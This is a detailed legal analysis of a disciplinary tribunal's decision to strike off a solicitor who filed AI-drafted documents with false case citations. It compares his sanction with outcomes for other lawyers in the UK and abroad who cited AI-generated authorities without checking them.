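| No order | Seriousness or culpability is so low that any sanction would be unfair |
| Reprimand | The misconduct is at the lowest level and unlikely to recur |
| Fine, with no upper limit | A reprimand is too little, but suspension is not justified |
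| Restriction order, alone or with another sanction | The public needs protection through conditions on how the lawyer works |
| Suspension for a fixed term, which the Tribunal can itself suspend | The misconduct is serious, but nothing requires striking off |
| Indefinite suspension | Striking off would fit the misconduct, but exceptional personal mitigation makes it unjust or the lawyer has a realistic prospect of recovering or retraining |
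| Striking off | Seriousness is at the highest level, and protecting the public or the profession's reputation requires it |

### Culpability and harm

The Tribunal assessed Kumar's culpability for the AI misconduct as "very high". It accepted that mistakes happen and that many are not a matter for a regulator. But Kumar had taken no proper steps to check his work or make sure his tools were reliable. He then repeated the misconduct after the SRA had pointed out and explained the errors, and the Tribunal gave this repetition "very substantial weight".

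Striking Kumar off was the right sanction. A lawyer might file one unchecked AI draft because he does not know how these tools fail, but Kumar knew by 9 April that his had failed. The SRA had asked him for copies of the cases, and looking for them would have exposed the problem. That makes it hard to accept the more generous reading of the April email, as a botched correction caused by the same misunderstanding rather than a new decision to take a risk.

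The Tribunal also found a "persistent lack of insight". It relied partly on Kumar's description of AI as a lawful drafting aid, which was poor evidence because the description was correct. The better evidence was that at the hearing, more than three months after the SRA had referred him to *Ayinde*, he was still arguing that the decision did not apply to him. Under the guidance, though, a lack of insight that calls a lawyer's future practice into question is a reason for suspension, and the entry on striking off does not mention insight.

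The Tribunal's reasons on sanction do not discuss Kumar's admissions, although the guidance lists open and frank admissions at an early stage as mitigation. Kumar admitted using AI within a day of each of the SRA's two enquiries. The Tribunal could have replied that he admitted it only when asked, or that his first admission came in an email full of new errors.

The Tribunal assessed the harm as "high", because not misleading a court is a cardinal duty and Kumar had abandoned his responsibilities as a regulated lawyer. It said that this had a "potentially unlimited impact", which is vague. A tribunal that relied on false citations could reach a wrong decision, and the guidance allows a panel to count such harm if it was foreseeable. Here the risk was fairly small, because the SRA had been a party to three of the four cases Kumar cited. The actual harm the judgment describes is mostly extra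 work for the SRA and the Tribunal.

### Acting for himself

The Tribunal gave Hitchens, the SRA's barrister, permission to make submissions on sanction because the case raised legal points of wider interest. He suggested that the AI allegation had some mitigating features, including that Kumar was representing himself and had no client.

The Tribunal accepted that Kumar's errors did less actual harm because he had no client who could lose a case through them. But it refused to treat self-representation as mitigation, because he was "seeking to be the direct beneficiary of his own misconduct".

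The Tribunal assesses harm and blame separately, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. The High Court took a similar approach in *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Sharma* (2010), an appeal about a solicitor who forged signatures for his own share deal. The Tribunal in that case had been lenient partly because no member of the public had suffered. Mr Justice Coulson thought this far too narrow, and rejected the idea that dishonesty in a solicitor's own business affairs is a much less serious offence.

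The Tribunal's reason does not cover everything Hitchens might have meant. A lawyer with a client also hopes to gain fees and reputation from winning, so self-interest hardly sets Kumar apart. Kumar said he was representing himself because he could not afford a lawyer, which left him with no colleague to read his drafts. That modest point in his favour concerns how the errors got through rather than who stood to gain from them.

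### Kumar's mitigation

Kumar asked the Tribunal to suspend him. He said he had suffered from depression and anxiety since 2020, and that unemployment and the death of his mother-in-law had made them worse. He was in severe financial hardship and was his family's main provider. He had no earlier disciplinary findings, had served his criminal sentence and was studying to become a solicitor. He also argued that he had a "right to be forgotten".

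Kumar's medical evidence was weak. He relied on fit notes, the certificates that tell an employer whether someone is well enough to work. The judgment gives dates for only one period of certified unfitness, from 1 June to 30 November 2026. He had filed the Answer in March and sent the April email on 9 April, so a certificate for that period could not show how ill he was when he wrote them. The guidance requires evidence from a suitably qualified practitioner that ill health affected the lawyer's ability to meet professional standards at the time of the misconduct. The High Court recorded that two of the three solicitors in *James* had produced reports from consultant psychiatrists, and they still lost.

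His illness also weakened his claim to the Tribunal that he posed no continuing risk to the public. If depression and anxiety had caused him to file false citations, and doctors expected him to be unfit for work until the end of November, it was not clear that the risk had passed.

Even so, the Tribunal seems to have applied too strict a test to the medical evidence. It said that the fit notes did not show such an impairment that Kumar "was exonerated from complying with his duties". Under the guidance, illness can count as personal mitigation and reduce a sanction if it affected the lawyer's conduct, even though he remains guilty. Kumar was entitled to this easier test, although he would probably have failed it too on the evidence that the Tribunal described.

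His poverty did help him on costs. The SRA accepted that he could not pay and did not seek costs, so the Tribunal made no costs order. This was in line with the guidance that panels should not order costs a lawyer is unlikely ever to be able to pay.

### Reputation and deterrence

Hardship counts for little in these cases because of *Bolton v The Law Society* (1994), the leading decision on the purpose of professional sanctions. Sir Thomas Bingham, then Master of the Rolls, said that a sanction may punish a solicitor, deter others and stop him from offending again. But its most fundamental purpose, he said, is to maintain the profession's reputation as one in which every member can be "trusted to the ends of the earth".

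A criminal court can reduce a sentence because the defendant's family will suffer. Bingham accepted that a tribunal should also consider the consequences of striking off, which might be "little short of tragic" for a solicitor and his family. But that hardship does nothing to reassure a member of the public who needs a trustworthy lawyer, and Bingham described the profession's reputation as "more important than the fortunes of any individual member".

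The Tribunal also relied on *Bolton* to answer Kumar's complaint about double punishment. Bingham said that it would be unjust to punish a solicitor again for an offence when he had already served a criminal penalty for it, but that a tribunal could still remove him to protect the profession's reputation. The Tribunal applied this to Kumar's conviction. It then pointed out that no court had punished him for the AI misconduct, so deterrence could carry more weight there. When quoting Bingham on deterrence, it wrote "tempted to act in the same way" where he had said "behave", which does not change the meaning.

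Fear of losing a career could plausibly deter careless errors by making lawyers read the judgments they cite. Lawyers are tempted to skip that check, even though nobody is tempted to cite a case that he believes is wrong. The Tribunal did not consider whether a long suspension would have been enough of a deterrent. Bingham himself hoped that suspension would make an offender "meticulous in his future compliance", which Kumar had not been.

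### A test made for dishonesty

The Tribunal said that it had considered the sanctions in order, starting with the least severe, and that Kumar's conduct was serious enough to require striking off "absent exceptional circumstances". It cited *Sharma* and *James* and found no such circumstances.

Both of those cases concerned solicitors whom the Tribunal had found dishonest. In *Sharma*, the solicitor had put eight forged signatures on five documents and then written to a third party that two directors had signed one of them. The Tribunal suspended him for three years, and the High Court held that it had been plainly wrong to treat the case as exceptional. Mr Justice Coulson drew three principles from earlier decisions:

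- a finding of dishonesty leads to striking off, save in exceptional circumstances;
- in a small residual category of cases, striking off would be disproportionate; and
- whether a case belongs in that category depends on such things as the nature and extent of the dishonesty, how long it lasted, whether the solicitor benefited and whether it harmed others.

*James* tied the test to dishonesty even more closely. Lord Justice Flaux said that the exceptional circumstances "must relate in some way to the dishonesty". He held that stress and depression were not enough, partly because a tribunal that finds a solicitor dishonest has already decided that, despite his illness, he knew he was telling his client something untrue, for example. That reasoning cannot apply to Kumar, because nobody alleged that he knew his citations were false. Flaux also contrasted dishonesty with "some lesser professional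 misconduct", and said that pressure at work might excuse carelessness or a mistake.

The guidance on exceptional circumstances comes under the heading of dishonesty. A separate passage covers cases without dishonesty, where striking off "can be appropriate" if, among other things, the misconduct is very serious in itself and the lawyer has departed very seriously from the required standards of integrity, probity and trustworthiness.

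A solicitor found to have been dishonest will be struck off unless he can show exceptional circumstances. Without that finding, there is no such presumption, and before striking him off the panel must explain why milder sanctions would not be enough. A panel that applies the dishonesty test to a careless lawyer risks skipping that explanation.

The Tribunal's reasoning is partly defensible. Before it asked about exceptional circumstances, it said that the conduct required striking off, so it may not have relied on a presumption. The guidance on indefinite suspension contains a similar exception, for "truly compelling and exceptional personal mitigation", and does not limit it to dishonesty. Kumar had also relied on *James* himself, so the Tribunal had reason to mention it. But the guidance also allows indefinite suspension where there is a realistic prospect of recovery or retraining. Kumar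 said that he was ill and was already on a training course, and the Tribunal never explained why he could not be suspended indefinitely on that basis.

### What courts have done without a finding of dishonesty

A better authority for striking off without dishonesty was available in *Emeana* (2013), which the guidance cites. Kingsley Napley's *The Law Society (Solicitors Regulation Authority) v Emeana, Ijewere and Ajanaku* (2013) reports that the SRA was appealing against light sanctions for three solicitors, one of whom had entered into a sham partnership. Two of them argued that suspension and striking off were for far more serious cases. Lord Justice Moses, whom Flaux quoted in *James*, said that a solicitor who lapses from the standards of integrity, probity and trustworthiness "should expect to be struck off", and that the sanction is "not reserved for offences of dishonesty". New Law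 Journal's *Afolabi v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2012) reports an earlier decision in which the judges said that striking off "may well be appropriate" in such cases.

Other judges have been less severe. Mohammed Dar, a Manchester solicitor, had recklessly helped three fraudsters to transfer an Islamic community centre that they did not control. The Tribunal found that he lacked integrity, but gave him a fine and a suspended suspension and let him keep working under restrictions. The SRA appealed. The High Court called this combination "unusual" but not wrong (2 Hare Court, 2020), though it varied the terms of the suspension (Crimeline's *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Mohammed Dar [2019] EWHC 2831 (Admin)*). It held that serious misconduct does not always require striking off or immediate suspension, but accepted that most cases would end in one or the other (Legal Futures, *Serious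 misconduct “does not mean automatic strike-off”*).

In the same year Mr Justice Mostyn said the starting point for a lack of integrity was suspension "at the very least", unless the facts were very unusual and venial. He found the law paradoxical because the Court of Appeal's definition made a lack of integrity sound worse than dishonesty, yet the sanction for it was generally lighter. Legal Futures' *Judge highlights “paradox” between solicitors’ honesty and integrity* quotes his remarks.

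The High Court has twice replaced striking off with suspension. In one case, a solicitor named Williams had "consciously and deliberately" made misrepresentations to the bank Northern Rock three times over five months. His appeal partly succeeded, and the judges suspended him for nine months for the remaining misconduct, as Legal Futures' *High Court substitutes nine-month suspension after overturning solicitor’s strike-off* reports. Kumar's errors were not deliberate, so the comparison makes the Tribunal's decision to strike him off harder to justify.

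The second decision, about a solicitor named Lorrell, gives the Tribunal more support. Legal Futures' *High Court criticises SDT's "lack of clarity" as it overturns strike-off* reports that Mr Justice Martin Spencer replaced his strike-off with a two-year suspension because no reasonable tribunal could have put the conduct at the high end of lack of integrity. Lorrell's earlier disciplinary finding came after the conduct in this case, so he had not had a chance to learn from it. Kumar had been given that chance, though only a day earlier and by an email rather than a ruling.

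These comparisons have limited force because the judges in both *Sharma* and *James* discouraged lawyers from looking for earlier cases with facts like their own. But the cases do show that a panel that finds a lack of integrity can still choose between suspension and striking off.

### Whether either allegation would have been enough

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal said it would have struck Kumar off for either allegation alone. Its guidance allows a panel to decide the seriousness of each allegation and the sanction it deserves separately, as long as the overall result is proportionate. If Kumar persuaded the High Court to quash one set of findings, the SRA could use the Tribunal's statement to argue that the order should stand on the other.

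The decision is weaker evidence of what AI misconduct alone deserves. The Tribunal considered the conviction sufficient for striking off, so it would have made the same order even if it had thought the false citations deserved only a fine. It therefore never had to test its view of the AI allegation by striking someone off for that alone.

The same three members of the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal had also just read that Kumar lied to investigators and exploited a vulnerable client, which makes it hard to imagine him as an otherwise blameless lawyer. Their reasons mix the allegations to some extent. In explaining the damage to the profession's reputation, the Tribunal relied on the public's expectation that a solicitor will not "be convicted of a criminal offence", which has nothing to do with citations. When dealing with the conviction, it found that Kumar had misled the regulator in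 "formal communications". The SRA had not alleged this about the conviction, so the Tribunal was probably thinking of the AI-drafted documents.

Hitchens, for the SRA, submitted that striking off was the "starting point" for the conviction but only "fell within the appropriate range" for the AI allegation. The Tribunal also assessed the harm slightly differently, as "very high" for the conviction and "high" for the false citations.

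The conviction would not inevitably have led to striking off either. *James* describes the case of Imran, a solicitor who gave police a false name for the driver of his speeding car and went to prison for two months. The Tribunal found him dishonest and suspended him for two years, and the High Court upheld the suspension because he had acted on the spur of the moment. Kumar's offence was planned, lasted for months and arose from his own field of law, so the Tribunal had stronger grounds for a severe sanction.

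The Tribunal said that each case turned on its own facts and that it did not seek to limit the discretion of its other divisions, although its discussion "may be of wider assistance". A future panel could cite the statement that either form of misconduct alone would have justified striking off as a sign of how seriously this panel viewed the misconduct, and still suspend or fine a lawyer instead.

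### The case for and against the sanction

The argument for striking Kumar off over the AI misconduct alone rests on the April email. Suspension is appropriate when a lawyer can be expected to learn from being caught. The SRA caught Kumar, explained the problem and referred him to the leading judgment, and he did the same thing the next day. His lack of insight in July gave the Tribunal little reason to think that a suspension of a year or two would change him. Courts and clients have to be able to rely on what a lawyer says the law is, and the Tribunal could reasonably conclude that they could not rely on Kumar.

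Against that, Kumar deceived nobody, had no client to harm and admitted using AI as soon as the SRA asked. The SRA did not allege dishonesty, the cases he cited were real, and the episode lasted about a month. The guidance calls for the least severe sanction that deals adequately with the misconduct. An indefinite suspension would have kept him out of practice until he could satisfy the Tribunal that he was well and knew how to check citations. Solicitors have received lighter sanctions for worse, deliberate misconduct. Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor avoids strike-off after deleting part of handover note* reports that the Tribunal only suspended a junior solicitor who had dishonestly deleted part of a colleague's handover note to hide his own failure.

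Striking off is easy to justify for the two allegations together. For the false citations alone, a long or indefinite suspension would probably have fitted the guidance and the earlier cases better, though striking off was within the range open to the Tribunal. On appeal, the High Court gives considerable weight to the Tribunal's view and intervenes only if the sanction was clearly inappropriate or rested on an error of law. Kumar could reasonably argue that the Tribunal's use of *Sharma* and *James* was an error of law, but he would also have to persuade the judges that the conviction alone did not justify striking him off.

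## How other lawyers who filed false citations were treated

In 2023, three years before Kumar's case reached the Tribunal, judges began catching lawyers who had filed false AI-generated citations. Few of those lawyers have been suspended or barred from practising, though many of the English cases are unfinished.

### The number of cases

The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, and several investigations are still open. Besides false citations, the SRA is looking at supervision and confidentiality, because some lawyers have typed confidential client information into public tools such as ChatGPT. Kumar's case may not be among the 42, since the SRA's own barrister found his errors and nobody had to report him.

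Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers, keeps a public tracker of UK cases with false citations. It had 12 entries in early September 2025 (Doughty Street Chambers, *12 False Citations/AI hallucinations Incidents in UK Courts*), 38 by early March 2026 (Doughty Street Chambers, *38 UK cases involving hallucinations*, March 2026) and 76, including Kumar's, by 3 September 2026 (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026).

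These are cases in which AI errors are "confirmed or suspected". Some involve people who represented themselves, whom legal regulators cannot discipline. Part of the growth may come from readers sending Lee judgments that he might otherwise miss, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in a year.

Lee's short note on Kumar repeats the phrase "non-existent cases" from the Tribunal's summary. The error doesn't affect the count, but a researcher who used the tracker to study which falsehoods get punished would put Kumar in the wrong group. Such sorting is also harder when judges leave out the names of suspected fakes. Lee quotes one who did this so that language models would not pick up the names from the published decision.

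A worldwide database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had more than 1,600 cases by June 2026, over 1,100 of them from US courts, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

### Lawyers who repeated the error

Of the lawyers in the English cases, the barrister Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman behaved most like Kumar. In March 2025 he drafted grounds of appeal in an immigration case that relied on *Y (China)* [2010] EWCA Civ 116. No such case exists, and the number belongs to a real case, *YH (Iraq)*. The immigration law service EIN describes the hearing that June in *Immigration tribunal warns on AI misuse after barrister relies on judgment invented*. Rahman told the Upper Tribunal that he was not relying on *YH (Iraq)*, and offered other authorities that did not deal with his point. The judges gave him a copy of *Ayinde* and asked him to reconsider over lunch. After lunch he assured them,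 on the basis of "ChatGPT research", that *Y (China)* was genuine.

The judges told the lawyer to produce the judgment he had cited, but he handed in internet print-outs. Later in June he wrote that he had meant to cite *YH (Iraq)*, and blamed illness. In July he accepted that *YH (Iraq)* was irrelevant too.

The Upper Tribunal found that Rahman had tried to mislead it and had acted without integrity, honesty or competence. It also found that he had not deliberately submitted false material, because he had not known at first that ChatGPT could invent cases. The two findings are consistent if the dishonesty was in what he said after the judges challenged him. The tribunal referred him to the Bar Standards Board.

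After someone had pointed them to *Ayinde*, both men went back to the software that had caused the problem. Rahman's conduct looks worse in that he cited an invented case and defended it, whereas Kumar cited real cases and admitted that the Answer contained errors.

(Another immigration barrister with the same surname, Chowdhury Rahman, got into similar trouble that autumn. A judge found that he had used ChatGPT and cited "entirely fictitious" cases, as Robbie reported in *Barrister risks disciplinary action over citing ‘entirely fictitious’ AI-generated cases* (2025). Accounts of the two are easy to mix up.)

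In an insolvency case, *Cork v Smith*, the large international firm Pinsent Masons sent the court a letter dated 30 March that contained false wording. When the judge noticed, the firm sent a second letter that called the wording a "summary conclusion", according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026). The judge thought this explanation aggravated the error, and worried that the firm was taking a "cavalier attitude" to accuracy.

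LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) gives a different account, saying that Pinsent Masons cited fictitious cases and then used AI again to draft the explanation. The blog is probably more reliable on the original error, because it quotes the judge, who wrote of "Purported Text". If LawFuel is right about the second letter, a well-resourced firm did almost exactly what Kumar did on 9 April, in the same spring. The judge publicly criticised the firm, and the SRA now has to consider the firm and three of its solicitors, apparently because the firm reported itself.

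### Lawyers who admitted it

The false citations most like Kumar's came from a small claim about the return of some goods. In *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), decided in the County Court at Dudley, Judge Grimshaw describes three faulty documents that AML Legal, a firm of solicitors, filed in support of its client's appeal. The firm cited *C v C* under a number that belongs to a different family case, and used it for two points it does not support. It gave *Grace v Black Horse* the number of a case against the Home Secretary. Two other authorities were real but irrelevant to the appeal.

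The documents also contained remarks that a lawyer would be unlikely to write to a court, such as "your client was a litigant in person". This suggested to the judge that the software had given the lawyer advice and the lawyer had filed it.

Mahmood Hussain, a solicitor since 1995, took responsibility. He explained that a paralegal had used research tools, including those in the firm's case management software, to produce summaries for internal use. Hussain had looked at the summaries without checking the cases. When the other side's barrister pointed out the errors, he brought in a barrister to write a new argument, which began by acknowledging the inaccurate citations. This was a much better response than Kumar's, but it was incomplete because two of the three faulty documents stayed in the papers for the hearing.

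The firm's director, Kossar Qureshi, said she had not been involved. Her name appeared at the end of the original argument, and the judge struggled to accept the explanation that software had put it there.

Judge Grimshaw placed the case "perhaps not at the higher end of the scale of seriousness". He attributed the errors to reckless disregard for accuracy, not to an attempt to mislead. He decided against contempt proceedings, partly because all the cases seemed to exist, both solicitors had apologised and taken a course on AI, and the errors took up court time but otherwise had little effect on the litigation. Hussain asked him not to involve the SRA, saying that everyone had learned from the episode, but the judge referred both solicitors to it. Under *Wingate*, recklessness about misleading a court can amount to a lack of integrity, so the referral could have serious consequences.

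The Upper Tribunal's *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State* (2026), a judgment from November 2025, deals with two immigration solicitors who had weaker excuses. Tahir Mohammed of TMF Immigration Lawyers had drafted an application that cited irrelevant or non-existent cases. According to Gazette.ie's *Solicitors under probe after false case citations* (2026), he reported himself to the SRA and admitted that he had put emails explaining Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to "improve" them. Zubair Rasheed of City Law Practice had signed a claim form with similar faults, and said that a part-time trainee had drafted the grounds without checking the references.

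Judge Lindsley rejected delegation as an excuse, as the Law Gazette reported, and the SRA is to investigate both men. Charlotin records one invented case in this judgment and four misrepresented ones, which are the kind of false citation that Kumar filed.

Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* says that many smaller firms have turned to free online tools, which it considers riskier. That fits Mohammed, but AML Legal had proper legal software and Pinsent Masons is not a small firm. The lawyers in these cases had different tools and budgets, but all sent out material that nobody had checked.

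The mildest outcome in England was for a former solicitor whom the Tribunal had struck off in 2011. Kingsley Napley describes the High Court case, *PSA v NMC and Tchampet* (2026), in which he represented someone facing the nursing and midwifery regulator. His false citations were very similar to Kumar's. None of his three authorities supported his points, and he quoted words from two of them that do not appear there. When confronted at the hearing, he immediately admitted that AI had produced the citations and promised to check his references personally in future. The judge warned him about contempt but took no further steps. Because he was no longer a solicitor, there was no regulator to refer him to.

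### A would-be immigration adviser

Raphael Folarin did not have a licence. He had applied to the Immigration Advice Authority for authorisation, which Kumar would now also need for immigration work, but it refused him because of 11 convictions between 2008 and 2013, including one for robbery. He appealed and represented himself. Legal Futures reports that the panel could not find the cases he cited and asked him directly whether he had used AI. He said he had asked ChatGPT for the top ten cases supporting each point, with an extract from each, and had not read the judgments.

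Folarin lost mainly because of his convictions and thin evidence about his working life. The panel added that his use of AI raised "significant concerns" about his integrity. It accepted that he was not a qualified lawyer, but he had a law degree and had completed the legal practice course, which Kumar had also enrolled on. It reasoned that a person who does not check the law in his own case may not check it for clients either, and that an immigration adviser's clients may be inexperienced or vulnerable.

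The panel in Folarin's appeal treated his conduct as evidence of how he would treat the public, which is what a licensing body most needs to know. This is a better answer to the argument that a self-represented lawyer harms nobody than the one Kumar's Tribunal gave, which relied on Kumar's self-interest.

### What the regulators have decided since

A referral only starts an investigation, and almost none of these investigations has produced a public result. As of early December 2026, Kumar's appears to be the only Tribunal judgment about AI-generated citations. It is not clear what the Bar Standards Board has done about Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman. ComplexDiscovery points out that the SRA has not said how many of its investigations might lead to a prosecution.

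The delay in prosecuting Mohammed or Rasheed is not surprising, because the SRA took nearly two years to start its original case against Kumar. At that pace, a prosecution of either would begin in the autumn of 2027. The AI allegations against Kumar moved faster only because his original case was already under way. His outcome is therefore both the most severe in England and the fastest, and slower cases may still end as severely.

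### Outcomes abroad

Foreign courts and regulators have finished more of their cases, and the results range from nothing to indefinite suspension.

On 25 August 2026, the date of Kumar's judgment, an appeal court in Maryland declined to refer a lawyer to the state's disciplinary body in *Benjamin v State*. ComplexDiscovery lists four reasons: the lawyer had filed the brief before the state's leading decision on AI; the errors were not excessive and included no invented cases; the lawyer had tried to correct them before the state filed its own brief; and the state claimed no harm. Kumar could have relied on only parts of that list. His cases were real and the SRA lost little more than the time it spent on them, but he filed nine months after *Ayinde* and his correction contained new errors.

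In Pennsylvania, Daniel Pallen filed briefs without reading the authorities he cited or checking that they existed. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reprimanded him in a split decision in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Cites Lack of Competent Representation in AI Misuse Case* (2026).

In *Scott v Illinois Human Rights Commission*, decided in July 2026, an Illinois appeal court fined Mason Cole $1,500 for each of ten false citations and quotations, $15,000 in all. Four were false quotations from statutes, one was a case that does not exist and five were real cases that do not say what Cole claimed. He told the court that he had cross-referenced his citations and had overlooked the problems because he was inexperienced in appeals. His response contained further errors. The judges said that fines would have to keep rising before they deterred anyone, and they sent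 their opinion to the state's disciplinary body.

In Australia, a solicitor in Victoria gave a family court judge a list of cases that neither she nor her staff could find. He confirmed that legal software had produced it with AI, apologised unconditionally and paid the other side's costs for the wasted hearing. The judge accepted the apology and thought he was unlikely to do it again, but referred him to the state regulator in the public interest. In August 2025 the regulator barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money, and put him under supervision for two years with quarterly reports. This was the first such penalty in Australia, according to The Guardian's *Lawyer caught using AI-generated false citations in court case penalised* (2025). The penalty seems the best designed of all these outcomes to prevent a repeat, because someone else is now responsible for checking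 his work.

The European Court of Human Rights went further and banned a Romanian lawyer from appearing before it for two years. Her submissions cited non-existent cases, added invented paragraphs to real ones and used others in ways that contradicted her own arguments. She admitted using AI but called the mistakes "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". The judges found a repeated pattern of substantive errors and concluded that she had not checked some citations at all. Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations* reports that the court's president approved the ban in November 2026. The ban covers only that court, which may restore her rights under its rules.

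Most of the suspensions involve a lie. In November 2023 a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day after he cited cases from ChatGPT and then blamed an intern. He had to serve 90 days, with two years' probation in place of the rest. In July 2026 a tribunal in Ontario suspended a lawyer for six months after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. Mach, in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied* (2026), suggests she may be the first Canadian lawyer suspended partly over AI. She had a clean record over a 30-year career (Mach, *‘Out of character’*, 2026).

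The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) shows how denying the use of AI can become the main problem. Two lawyers, Sethi and Rounds, told the US federal appeal court that their errors were innocent typing mistakes, and repeatedly denied that AI might have caused them. The judges then found similar problems in other briefs that one or other of the lawyers had filed. They disciplined both, suspended Sethi for six months, and remarked that there was "no upside" to denying the use of AI. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals imposed a matching suspension in the immigration courts, although Sethi argued that a duty to disclose or verify his use of AI would protect the public well enough.

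Georgia's supreme court barred the prosecutor Deborah Leslie from appearing before it for six months after she repeatedly filed wrong or fictitious citations in a murder case, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*.

Disbarments for AI-generated citations are hard to find, and there may be none yet. The closest case is from Ohio. The state's supreme court unanimously suspended Arleesha Wilson indefinitely on 24 November 2026, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Wilson had cited four non-existent cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. A federal judge ordered her to produce them or explain why she could not. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases, and at a later hearing she offered three different ones. She admitted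 using AI only when the judge asked.

The judge also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases, and fined her $7,500. But the disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. One couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, and by the time of her disciplinary hearing she had paid none of the court-ordered penalties. It is therefore impossible to tell what sanction she would have received for the false citations alone.

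### Kumar compared with the others

| Lawyer | Kind of falsehood | Repeated after a challenge | Candour | Client | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Real cases, wrong numbers, quotations and points | Yes | Admitted AI use each time the SRA asked | None | Struck off, also for a conviction |
| Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman | Invented case | Yes | Insisted that it was real | Yes | Referral |
| Pinsent Masons | Invented wording | Yes, in a second misleading letter | Poor at first | Yes | Firm and three solicitors before the SRA |
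| Hussain and Qureshi (AML Legal) | Real cases, wrong numbers and points | No, but left two documents in place | Hussain admitted it; judge doubted part of the explanation | Yes | Referral |
| Mohammed | Non-existent or irrelevant cases | Not reported | Reported himself | Yes | SRA investigation |
| Rasheed | False or irrelevant cases | Not reported | Blamed a trainee | Yes | SRA investigation |
| Representative in *Tchampet* | Unsupported points, invented quotations | No | Admitted it at once | Yes | Warning only |
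| Folarin | Non-existent cases | No | Admitted it when asked | None | Registration refused, mainly for convictions |
| Lawyer in *Benjamin* | Inaccuracies, no invented cases | No | Tried to correct the errors early | Yes | No referral |
| Cole | Mostly misdescribed cases and false quotations | Yes | Blamed inexperience | Yes | $15,000 fine, opinion sent to regulator |
| Victorian solicitor | Cases that nobody could find | No | Apologised and paid costs | Yes | Two years' supervision, no practice of his own |
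| Romanian lawyer | Invented and misused cases | Repeated pattern | Admitted AI use, played down the errors | Yes | Two-year ban from one court |
| Crabill | Authorities generated by ChatGPT | Not reported | Blamed an intern | Yes | 90 days' suspension served, then probation |
| Sethi | AI hallucinations | Similar problems in other briefs | Denied using AI | Yes | Six-month suspension |
| Wilson | Four invented cases, seven misrepresented | Yes | Evasive until questioned in court | Yes | Indefinite suspension, also for other misconduct |

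Candour best fits the outcomes of the finished cases, though Kumar is a major exception. Crabill, Sethi, Wilson and the Ontario lawyer lied or evaded questions, and each lost the right to practise for a time. The lawyer in Maryland and the representative in *Tchampet* owned up early and faced few consequences. If candour had decided the outcome, Kumar would have been treated much like the Victorian solicitor, because he promptly admitted using AI and was not accused of dishonesty. ComplexDiscovery makes a similar point when it contrasts him with Crabill.

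Repetition explains some of the difference, and Kumar's Tribunal relied heavily on it. Nobody in the table who stopped at the first challenge has yet been removed from a register or suspended indefinitely. But lawyers who repeat an error usually also evade questions about it. Rahman did both when he came back from lunch and insisted that his case was genuine, and so did Wilson when she offered the judge three substitutes. Kumar is almost the only person here who repeated the error while admitting it, so there is little evidence beyond his case of how much repetition matters without evasion. Cole also repeated his errors and paid a fine, and ComplexDiscovery mentions no finding that he was dishonest.

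Whether a false citation invents a case or misdescribes a real one seems to matter less than one might expect. Judge Grimshaw and the Maryland court both counted it in the lawyers' favour that the cases were real. But the Illinois court charged Cole the same $1,500 for misdescribing a real case as for citing one that does not exist. The flat rate has some merit, because a misdescribed case is harder to detect than an invented one. Kumar had cited only real cases, and his Tribunal accepted that the distinction could matter, but it still imposed its most severe sanction.

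Lawyers who represented themselves have not obviously benefited from having no client. Kumar, Folarin and Bandla, a former solicitor whose grounds of appeal the High Court struck out, all represented themselves and lost badly. But all three had other problems. Two had criminal convictions, and the third had previously been struck off. Clients can suffer more than their lawyers. In *Flycatcher v Affable*, a trademark case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York lawyer kept repeating and obscuring his errors until the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a trial.

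Other misconduct may be the most important factor. Kumar had a criminal conviction, and Wilson had neglected clients and left large judgments unpaid. Folarin's convictions alone would have kept him out. The Tribunal said that it would have struck Kumar off just for the false citations, but nobody in the table has yet permanently or indefinitely lost the right to practise for false citations without other misconduct. The Tribunal may be stricter than courts and regulators elsewhere.

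The outcomes also depended on the powers of the body deciding the case. The European Court of Human Rights can bar a lawyer from its own hearings but cannot take away a Romanian licence. The Illinois judges could impose a fine, and they considered ordering legal education but concluded that the rules might not allow it. Kumar was already before a disciplinary tribunal that had the power to end his registration. If he had made the same errors in a county court, the result would probably have been the same as Hussain's, a public rebuke and a letter to the SRA.

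The table's fifteen rows were chosen to cover the range, out of more than 1,600 cases worldwide, and they are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Several of the cases are unfinished, and the rules differ from country to country. Timing also matters. The Maryland lawyer benefited from having filed before the state's leading decision on AI, an excuse that fewer lawyers anywhere can now use. The evidence is enough to say that lying makes things worse and that early correction helps. The SRA's decision on AML Legal will be a fairer test of the other factors, because the firm's solicitors filed nearly the same kinds of false citation as Kumar but did not have his conviction or send a second set.

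## Checks meant to stop false citations

The lawyer who drafts a document, a supervisor, the other side and finally the judge can each catch a false citation. Since *Ayinde*, regulators and courts in England and Wales have focused on the lawyer and the supervisor, who can stop the error before it wastes anyone else's time.

### The SRA and the Law Society

In its warning notice of 17 August 2026, the SRA tells lawyers to be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has "a verifiable citation" and advances their argument. A lawyer who did this would catch invented cases, wrong numbers and most misdescribed cases. The list omits quotations, so it does not directly cover the words that Kumar wrongly attributed to *James*. The check that a case advances the argument is also loose, since Kumar presumably thought that *Baxendale-Walker* advanced his.

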